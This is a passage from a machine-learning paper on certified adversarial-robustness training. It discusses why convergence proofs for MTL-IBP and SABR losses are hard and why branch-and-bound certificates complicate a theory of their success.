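A convergence proof for these methods faces some obstacles (the arguments here are new). If the MTL-IBP loss on an example falls below $\alpha \log 2$, the IBP loss is below $\log 2$ and IBP certifies the example. A proof could aim for that threshold, but with $\alpha = 0.01$, the value AD-CERT uses on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. A low SABR loss doesn't imply a certificate on the full box. Unlike the IBP loss, the SABR loss can also be discontinuous in the weights. When two points in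 the box tie for the highest loss, a tiny change in the weights can make the attack switch from one to the other, and the small boxes around them may have very different bounds.

At small radii, many of these methods' certificates come from branch and bound, so a theorem about IBP certificates would also not fully explain their success. A fuller theory would have to predict which trained networks a complete verifier can verify within its time limit.
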